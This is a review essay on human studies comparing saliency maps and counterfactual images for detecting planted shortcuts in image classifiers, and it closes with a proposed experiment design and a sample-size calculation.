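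The clearest case of a person labelling the cue itself is the classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, with water jets as the planted shortcut. A human teacher looked at before-and-after pairs and marked the water jet as spurious, along with two other directions. After retraining, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a jet, where the shortcut had been causing errors, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. But the teacher was the paper's first author, who already knew that the water jet was the planted cue.

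## How well do people find planted shortcuts with saliency maps?

Unlike the teacher in the fireboat experiment, an auditor usually doesn't know what the shortcut is, or whether there is one. Several studies have tested how people use saliency maps to judge flawed classifiers, and counterfactual images would have to improve on those results. The maps worked best when the cue was large, visible and separate from the object, such as snow behind a wolf.

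### Snow behind the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which finds the patches of a picture that matter to a classifier by fitting a simple model to its predictions on altered copies of the picture. To test LIME with people, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Its training set had 20 pictures, and snow was in the background of every wolf picture but none of the husky pictures.

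"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a wolf-husky classifier that relied on snow. The students had all taken a machine learning course. Two predictions were wrong: a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's maps. The number who named snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

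No group looked at the pictures a second time without maps, so some of that gain may come from the second look. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier, and the maps might have lowered their trust in a sound one too.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a better-controlled version with 242 people in eight groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Six groups also had saliency maps while studying, but nobody had them during the test. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing wolves from huskies didn't help. The usefulness of a map after $K$ study pictures is

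$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without maps}}$$

The overall utility combines the three rounds.

| Shown while studying | Accuracy in last round | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20 |
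| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 1.06 |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map. An unrelated map didn't help, so the benefit can't come just from having something extra to look at. This is good evidence that people can learn a biased classifier's rule from a heatmap.

But snow is an easy cue to identify because it covers a large area outside the animal and is easy to name. Once a map highlights the ground instead of the wolf, a viewer can readily infer that the classifier is using snow. Twelve of the 27 students in the 2016 study had suspected snow without seeing a map.

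### From seeing the background to rejecting the model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) similarly planted backgrounds by putting every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier was 97% accurate on the scenes with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds.

Researchers compared 15 kinds of saliency map with an ideal map, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the ideal map put all the weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. A second ideal map weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene. Every method then scored at least 0.78, and one of the two that had scored below 0.08 now scored highest, at 0.98. Most of the maps marked the background,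 but the ranking depends heavily on the choice of ideal map.

In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. The table gives median ratings.

| Map | Normal model | Planted backgrounds | Wrong training labels |
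|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants were unsure about the model with planted backgrounds and did not convincingly reject it. That conclusion is rather severe, given that two median ratings fell from 4 to 2. Still, the ratings varied widely, and some people recommended the model even though most said the map had not highlighted what they expected. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because of its predictions. Since every participant saw maps, the study can't show how much the maps contributed.

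Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive the model's predictions of a class are to a concept the user has chosen.

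| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: normal model | Warned: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without an explanation, people rated the flawed model at least as highly as the normal one. SmoothGrad was a modest improvement, lowering the flawed model's median rating to 3, the middle of the scale. Warning people about spurious cues didn't lower it further. The median fell below 3 only for people who had both the warning and TCAV, which requires someone to choose in advance which concept to test.

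### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues also scored the maps without human participants. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each task, they gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a classifier used the cue, they added it to pictures that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the model "spurious" if the cue switched more than 85% of the predictions to its class, and "normal" if each cue switched fewer than 10%.

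Their measures use the similarity $S$ between two maps, again computed as SSIM. The map for the spurious (biased) model is $E_b$, and the map for the normal model is $E_n$. A picture without the cue is $x$, the same picture with the cue is $x^+$, and an ideal map that marks only the cue is $m$.

- Known Spurious Signal Detection (K-SSD) is $S(E_b(x^+), m)$. A high score means that the map marks the cue when the picture contains it.
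- The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) is $S(E_b(x), E_n(x))$. It represents an auditor who doesn't know the cue and has only pictures without it. A high score is bad, because the flawed model's maps then look normal.
- The False Alarm Measure (FAM) is $S(E_n(x^+), E_b(x^+))$. A high score is bad here too, because the map looks much the same whether or not the model uses the cue.
- A variant, FAM-GT, is $S(E_n(x^+), m)$, which shows how closely the normal model's map resembles a map of the cue alone.

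As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

K-SSD looks encouraging for the hospital tag until it is set beside FAM-GT, which repeats the comparison on a model that ignores the tag:

| Map | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
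| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the score is 0.09 to 0.21 higher when the model uses the tag. On the dog pictures, the model's use of the tag barely changes the score, and the plain gradient marks the tag slightly better when the model ignores it. A highlighted tag on a dog picture is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

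The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On hand X-rays without the tag, CCM was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the maps from the shortcut model and the normal model did differ. The tag might not be the cause, since maps from two normal models with different random starting weights could differ as much. An auditor also usually has no normal model to compare against.

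*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* classed the blurred background as a non-visible cue. Its K-SSD scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, far below those for the tag. However, the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the size of the drop is uncertain. TCAV also performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers supplied it as the concept to test.

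### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures have no clear zero point. When they replaced the heatmaps in a toy task with pure noise, K-SSD was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for an ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the score probably depends on how the maps are scaled. A K-SSD of 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without a control.

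Their alternative replaces the auditor with a second neural network, which looks at one explanation and guesses whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. If this network is well trained, its average loss in bits is approximately

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_n, P_b)$$

where $P_n$ and $P_b$ are the distributions of explanations from normal and spurious models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Few of the networks were accurate enough for this to hold, so the Explainer Divergence Score is simply the network's accuracy, with 0.5 as the chance level.

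Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each of three cues: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. They trained the guessing network on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, a set of rendered 3D scenes. Influential training pictures scored 0.68 to 0.89 across both sets, and extracted concepts scored 0.57 to 0.74.

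Heatmaps therefore contain more information about a model's flaws than the other tests suggest, but much of it isn't the kind an auditor looks for. An ideal heatmap should reveal nothing on a picture that neither contains the cue nor belongs to the affected class. On such pictures, the score was 0.49 in the toy task but at least 0.98 for the real maps on 3dshapes. The guessing network must have found some other trace of the biased training, though Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of it in the maps.

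The network also had an advantage that no auditor has, because it learned from labelled maps of 140 models, half of them trained with the same cue it had to detect. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that a trained program can use the maps but not whether people can.

### An idealised map

Poor maps may not be the only problem. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to compare two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correct labels. The other had learned from pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains and buses, so its flaw was bad labelling, not a planted shortcut. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures. The study tested an idealised map that followed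 simple rules, and the difference between the two models' highlighting always indicated the correct choice.

| Explanation | Accuracy, maps only while studying | Accuracy, maps also during the test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Idealised map | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps scored 67.8%. No group with maps differed significantly from that after correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop in the group that saw SmoothGrad maps during the test was close to significant. The study had 42 participants in seven groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But the people who had the idealised map during the test didn't score close to 100%, as they should have if they had understood it.

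The idealised map did seem to help people describe the models. Five of the 12 people who had it mentioned differences in how the models mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with ordinary maps. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring didn't change negative answers, compared with four of the 12 with the idealised map and three of the 24 with ordinary maps. Im and colleagues suggest that explanations can cause people to miss simple patterns. The groups are very small, but the results suggest that describing a model well and predicting its answers are separate skills, and that a study should test both.

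### Where, but not what

A heatmap's usefulness depends largely on the type of cue. Snow and hospital tags each occupy their own part of the image, so an auditor who knows that the model relies on that part can usually guess the cue. But even a perfect heatmap of the blurred X-rays would highlight the background without showing that its sharpness mattered.

Colin and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard classifier often confuses. They repeated the husky experiment with 241 people, and none of the six kinds of map improved people's predictions of the classifier's answers (utility 0.90 to 1.00). They suggest that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but they compared only three datasets,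 which also differ in other ways. In one of them, maps helped non-experts learn how a classifier separated two families of leaves, so maps can sometimes reveal cues on the object itself. Fel, one of the same researchers, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

A cue can also lack a corresponding region in the image. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained one face-recognition model on balanced synthetic faces and two on biased sets. In one biased set, all the dark-skinned faces looked straight ahead, and in the other, all the light-skinned ones did. The flaw comes from training data that has no turned heads of one skin tone, and a heatmap cannot highlight what is missing from the training data.

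Forty people compared heatmaps from the fair model and a biased one, in 32 trials each. Against the model biased on dark-skinned faces, they chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is about chance. Against the model biased on light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time ($p = 0.005$). That test apparently treats each choice as independent, although every participant made many, so the evidence that the maps misled people is weaker than the $p$-value suggests. Participants' confidence wasn't reliably related to the models' fairness, so an auditor couldn't have used it to tell good judgements from bad ones.

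## Do people find the shortcut more accurately with counterfactual images?

No published study appears to compare diffusion counterfactuals with saliency maps by asking people to identify a planted shortcut, so the evidence is partial. Other kinds of counterfactual image helped people find a planted flaw in two small experiments, but a larger and more careful experiment found no overall advantage over a sorted grid of ordinary pictures. None of the three experiments included saliency maps, and the best-known study that did include them had no planted shortcut.

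### The Two4Two experiment

Sixt and colleagues ran the larger experiment with their classifier of the abstract Two4Two animals. The classifier relied mainly on leg position, partly on the planted body colour and only slightly on the planted block shape.

The 240 participants were fluent English speakers with academic degrees, recruited online. Each saw one of three displays:

- The **grid** had 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other.
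- The **counterfactual** display had the same layout, but each row showed one animal changing step by step as its score moved from one class to the other. The original picture was not shown.
- The **concept** display had example pictures with highlighted regions, grouped by patterns in the network's internal activity.

The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture exactly. The network computes features $\varphi(x)$ and a score $w^\top\varphi(x)+b$. Moving the features a distance set by $\alpha$ along the weights $w$, then inverting, gives the edited picture:

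$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

The score changes by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$. This method needs no separate generator or search, so it avoids some of the problems of diffusion audits, but it works only on classifiers built this way.

Participants then judged whether each of five named features was relevant to the classifier. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with results from an earlier study of the grid alone.

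| Feature | Correct answer | Grid, first study | Grid, main study | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 86.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Body colour | Relevant | 48.8 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 74.4 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 86.0 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 73.4 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |
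| People analysed | | 43 | 71 | 62 | 59 |

Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and main tests before collecting data. They predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid, but the difference between 84.5% and 80.8% was not significant ($p = 0.44$).

The differences on single features are more informative, though their tests were not preregistered. Counterfactuals helped people recognise the planted colour cue (82.3% against 59.2%) but made them worse at dismissing the background (79.0% against 95.8%). Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.033$ for each).

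The edits also changed the background slightly, which explains nearly all the background errors. The average change was 0.045 for the background and 0.440 for body colour, according to a separate network trained to measure the animals' properties. Twenty-one participants noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. In total, 13 people in the counterfactual group got this question wrong.

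An auditor needs to recognise real cues without raising false alarms. Subtracting the share of people who wrongly called the background relevant from the share who recognised the colour cue gives 61 points for counterfactuals and 55 for the grid. The counterfactuals' advantage on colour therefore looks much smaller once their extra false alarms are counted. However, they didn't make people more suspicious of everything, since people judged posture about as accurately as with the grid.

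How much a feature changed in the edits was also a poor guide to how much the classifier uses it. Block shape changed almost as much as leg position (0.624 against 0.662), although the classifier uses block shape far less. The two features occur together in most of the training pictures, so the network may have learned to draw them together.

Exclusions could have affected the comparison. After the study, two annotators read participants' written answers, and the team removed 48 people who had copied answers or badly misunderstood the task. They included 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 in the grid group. If everyone removed had scored 50%, including them would give an accuracy of 76.7% for counterfactuals and 77.3% for the grid. Accuracy with the grid also varied between studies, rising from 74.4% to 93.0% on block shape.

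The grid is a strong baseline because it lets people compare many pictures and scores, but people using it still often miss subtle cues. In an earlier pilot by Schuessler and colleagues, 30 people used a grid of 150 pictures, and only 43% found a planted colour cue and 47% a planted rotation cue.

People's reasoning also limited what they found. Many expected a relevant feature to match the class in every picture, and most of them missed the colour cue. One person rejected colour because some animals of both kinds were blue. Better images might not fix this, because a classifier can use a cue that is only sometimes decisive.

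The study did not test saliency heatmaps. Its concept display highlighted regions as heatmaps do, and participants struggled to tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. But the highlights marked patterns only weakly correlated with the classifier's score, so the display's poor result is weak evidence about ordinary heatmaps.

### Naming a flaw without a list

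The Two4Two participants judged features already listed for them. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set a harder task by asking people to describe a classifier's behaviour in their own words.

Their classifier predicted from road scenes whether a car could turn right. They deliberately trained it so that vehicles on the left could also affect the prediction. The counterfactuals came from a generative adversarial network that represents a scene as movable blobs, so an edit can move a car as well as change its appearance.

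Zemni and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning and split them into two groups of 20. Everyone studied 16 pictures with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each. Both groups then predicted the classifier's answers for 12 new pictures, without explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" in their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
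| With counterfactuals | 70% | 65% |
| Without | 52.5% | 0% |

Thirteen people in one group and none in the other mentioned the left side. The groups were too small to measure the benefit precisely, but a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. This is the clearest evidence that counterfactual images can help people find a flaw they weren't told to look for.

The scoring was crude because any answer containing the word "left" counted. The study also didn't include a classifier without the shortcut for comparison, so it can't rule out that edits that often moved cars on the left prompted people to mention those cars even if the classifier ignored them. The people without counterfactuals had no other explanation to study, so the result doesn't show that counterfactuals work better than a heatmap.

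The prediction test was adapted from the wolf and husky experiment of Colin and colleagues. In that experiment, people who studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were 1.34 times as accurate as people without them. The ratio for the counterfactuals here is 1.33. The tasks are too different to rank the methods, but the similar ratios are a reason not to assume that counterfactuals are better than heatmaps.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a similar experiment with two programs that play Space Invaders. One couldn't see its own ship's position and the other was normal, but they scored about equally well. Sixty people, none of them machine learning experts, watched a video of each program and tried to identify the flawed one. They then studied counterfactual game screens, in which the program would have chosen a different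 move, and tried again.

| Counterfactual screens | Chose the flawed program, before | After | Named the flaw, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edits | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Similar screens from real games | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

For this task, closeness to the original image seems to have mattered more than realism. The generated edits were less realistic than the real screens but closer to the original, whereas the real screens often differed from it in many ways, which confused people.

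Participants also saw a map highlighting the differences between each pair of screens. Those shown the generated edits most often said they had relied mainly on this map, so part of the benefit came from being shown where to look. The researchers had also adjusted the generator for the flawed program to make its edits more visible. An auditor who didn't know which program was flawed couldn't do that. No group took a second look without counterfactuals, but the much weaker result for real screens suggests that a second look alone wasn't enough.

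### Counterfactuals against heatmaps

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) made the direct comparison that these experiments lack. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and randomly assigned people to see one of three types of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME maps or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They analysed data from 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care.

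Participants saw 12 X-rays and predicted the classifier's answer to each. A slider blended the original X-ray into its counterfactual or heatmap. Afterwards, participants described what they thought the classifier's answers depended on, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

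| Measure | Advantage over LIME | Advantage over LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what it uses | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the classifier | Not significant | 0.58 |

Satisfaction and trust don't show that people understood the classifier. People with LIME maps trusted it about as much as people with counterfactuals did, although they were much worse at predicting its answers. In an audit, greater trust could be harmful, because a good explanation should make people trust a flawed classifier less.

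The large advantage in prediction is also less impressive because people could see the explanation while predicting. A counterfactual moves towards the opposite class, so people could read the classifier's answer from the direction of the edit. If the edit made the lungs clearer, the classifier must have answered "pneumonia" for the original, and if it made them cloudier, "healthy". A heatmap doesn't reveal the answer so directly. Zemni and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the explanations before the test.

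The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding, but the experiment had no planted shortcut and so no known correct answer. Mertes and colleagues gave full marks for mentioning cloudiness, or opacity, because the training labels were based on it. They didn't test whether the classifier relied on opacity alone. People with heatmaps often mentioned the abdomen, spine or armpits instead, and got no credit. These participants may have misread the maps, but they were right if the classifier did use those regions.

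The image generator could also have favoured opacity. It learned to translate between X-rays labelled healthy and X-rays labelled as showing opacity, with an added penalty when the classifier's prediction didn't change. With this penalty, 95% of edits changed the prediction, up from 38%, so the classifier clearly influenced the edits, though the labels may have too.

Mertes and colleagues showed that laypeople can describe a change in texture more easily from an edited picture than from a heatmap, which matters for cues such as colour casts. They caution that the advantage may not extend to tasks that depend on the presence or position of objects.

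Later work hasn't filled the gap. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, five of which used counterfactuals. They call GANterfactual the most rigorous evaluation but note that its participants weren't experts. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong answers, and two of those found a benefit.

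### What the diffusion studies asked

Some user studies do involve diffusion models, but their questions were about the images more than about the classifier.

In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) introduced DiffEx, which uses a vision-language model to list possible features, such as a bird's beak shape, then edits each one with a text-to-image diffusion model and measures how the classifier's score changes. They compared it with Grad-CAM and StylEx, an older counterfactual method. Thirty-five people looked at pictures of birds and chose, from four options, the feature that best explained the edited image.

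| Method | What people saw with the original | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Edited picture with a heatmap over it | 53.0% |
| StylEx | Edited picture | 76.5% |
| DiffEx | Edited picture and the name of the edited feature | 88.4% |

The DiffEx group was shown the feature's name, so its high score is not surprising. Comparing StylEx with Grad-CAM is fairer, since neither came with a name. But the correct answer was the edited feature, and a Grad-CAM map isn't designed to show the difference between two pictures. The test therefore measures how easily people can recognise an edit, not whether they can tell what a classifier relies on.

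The bird classifier had no planted shortcut. Kazimi and colleagues found what looks like a natural shortcut in another classifier, which was more likely to label an animal a dog when a collar was added, but they didn't test whether participants could discover it. In a separate survey, 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, and the average was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. The Two4Two results suggest that unrelated changes could cause false alarms.

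*Diffexplainer* (2024) generates pictures that strongly activate a classifier or one of its internal features. These aren't counterfactuals, because they don't start from an input picture. In its survey, 100 computer science students saw real photographs with a region highlighted and rated how closely a generated image resembled that region. The average rating was 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images from an older method. The survey didn't test whether the students could find a shortcut.

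The same paper did plant a shortcut, in an age classifier whose training data matched each age group with one ethnicity. The generated faces appear to show the bias, but the paper presents them only as examples and didn't include them in the survey.

A related method, *DEXTER* (2025), came closer to a controlled test by training classifiers with and without a planted gender bias, which gave it the control model that most studies lack. One hundred online workers rated how well text reports about these classifiers reflected whether the bias was present. However, the workers were judging text, and the bias was already mentioned in the question they answered.

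The table compares the main studies. None combines diffusion counterfactuals, a planted flaw and a saliency condition.

| Study | Image generator | Planted flaw | Saliency condition | No-explanation baseline | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | Invertible network | Body colour, block shape | No | Sorted grid | 84.5% against 80.8% correct, not significant |
| Zemni and colleagues | Adversarial network | Cars on the left | No | Yes | 65% against 0% mentioned the flaw |
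| *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* | Autoencoder and adversarial training | Program blind to its ship | No | Same people, beforehand | 60% named the flaw, up from 0% |
| Mertes and colleagues | Adversarial network | None | LIME and LRP | No | Better predictions and descriptions than with heatmaps |
| Kazimi and colleagues | Diffusion | None | Grad-CAM | No | 88.4% against 53.0% recognised the edited feature |
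| *Diffexplainer* | Diffusion, not counterfactual | None in the survey | No | No | Resemblance rated 3.08 against 2.40 |

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would test whether people identify a planted shortcut more accurately with diffusion counterfactuals than with saliency maps. Two4Two would suit this experiment well because people have few expectations about its unfamiliar animals, and the program can plant a cue either on the animal or in the background. Saliency maps should work well for a background cue and poorly for body colour, because body colour occupies the same pixels as the legs.

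The experiment needs three types of classifier: one that relies on body colour, one that relies on background colour, and a control that uses neither. Before recruiting participants, researchers could confirm which colour, if either, each classifier uses by redrawing pictures with only one property changed. Training ten classifiers of each type, and using all of them equally in every condition, would keep the result from depending on one unusual classifier.

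Each participant would examine one classifier under one of three conditions:

1. Pictures and the classifier's scores, arranged in a sorted grid.
2. The same pictures and scores, with Grad-CAM heatmaps.
3. The same pictures and scores, with diffusion counterfactuals.

Three classifiers and three conditions make nine groups. The pictures should be a random sample, not the most convincing examples. The image generator should be trained without any information about the planted cue, as it would be in a real audit. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer is a reasonable choice because it has the best record of robust flips, but it would first need to be tested on these animals.

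Participants should be told that the classifier may or may not have a flaw, and then describe in their own words what it relies on. They should see a multiple-choice list only after submitting that answer, because they could learn from the list what to look for. Two people would score the descriptions without knowing which group each came from. A description should count only if it says that the classifier uses the cue, not if it merely mentions a colour. Participants could then predict the classifier's answers to new pictures, with the explanations removed.

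Questions about satisfaction and trust can come last, but they shouldn't decide the result. A question about whether the classifier is ready for use shouldn't decide it either, because people in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues approved a classifier even when they knew it was biased.

The main measure would be the share of people who name the cue when the classifier uses it (hits) minus the share who name it for the control (false alarms). If counterfactuals raised both equally, they would have made people more suspicious without making them more accurate. For hit rates $h$ and false-alarm rates $f$, with $c$ for counterfactuals and $s$ for saliency maps, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

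$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,\big[h_c(1-h_c) + h_s(1-h_s) + f_c(1-f_c) + f_s(1-f_s)\big]}{\big[(h_c - f_c) - (h_s - f_s)\big]^2}$$

The two main tests, one for each cue, should each use a significance level of 2.5% to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The 2.5% level gives $z_1 = 2.24$, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives $z_2 = 0.84$.

A hit rate of 65% with counterfactuals would match the result of Zemni and colleagues. The hit rate for heatmaps is harder to guess, and 50% is a cautious choice because it gives the largest variance. With a false alarm rate of 10% in both conditions, the formula gives $9.51 \times 0.6575 / 0.0225$, or 278 people per group. The table shows how this number changes with the assumptions.

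| Hits, counterfactuals | Hits, saliency maps | False alarms, both | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 10% | 153 | 1,377 |
| 65% | 50% | 10% | 278 | 2,502 |
| 65% | 50% | 21% | 342 | 3,078 |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 637 | 5,733 |

The 21% in the third row is the false-alarm rate for the background in the Two4Two counterfactual group. Hit rates could also be lower than assumed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), people used pictures generated by nine tools to try to identify triggers that researchers had hidden in image classifiers. No single tool helped them succeed more than half the time, and none helped with triggers based on the style of the whole image.

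These groups are much larger than those in the existing studies. Mertes and colleagues calculated that they needed 37 people per condition, but they were comparing average scores. For a yes-or-no outcome such as naming the cue, a study with two groups of 37 could reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more, even without a control model.

Comprehension checks should come before people are assigned to a condition, and the analysis should include everyone assigned. Otherwise, a confusing explanation could look better because the people it confused were removed. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one explanation with their grid would cost about £1,400 for 80 people in each group. At that rate, the version with 2,502 people would cost about £22,000.
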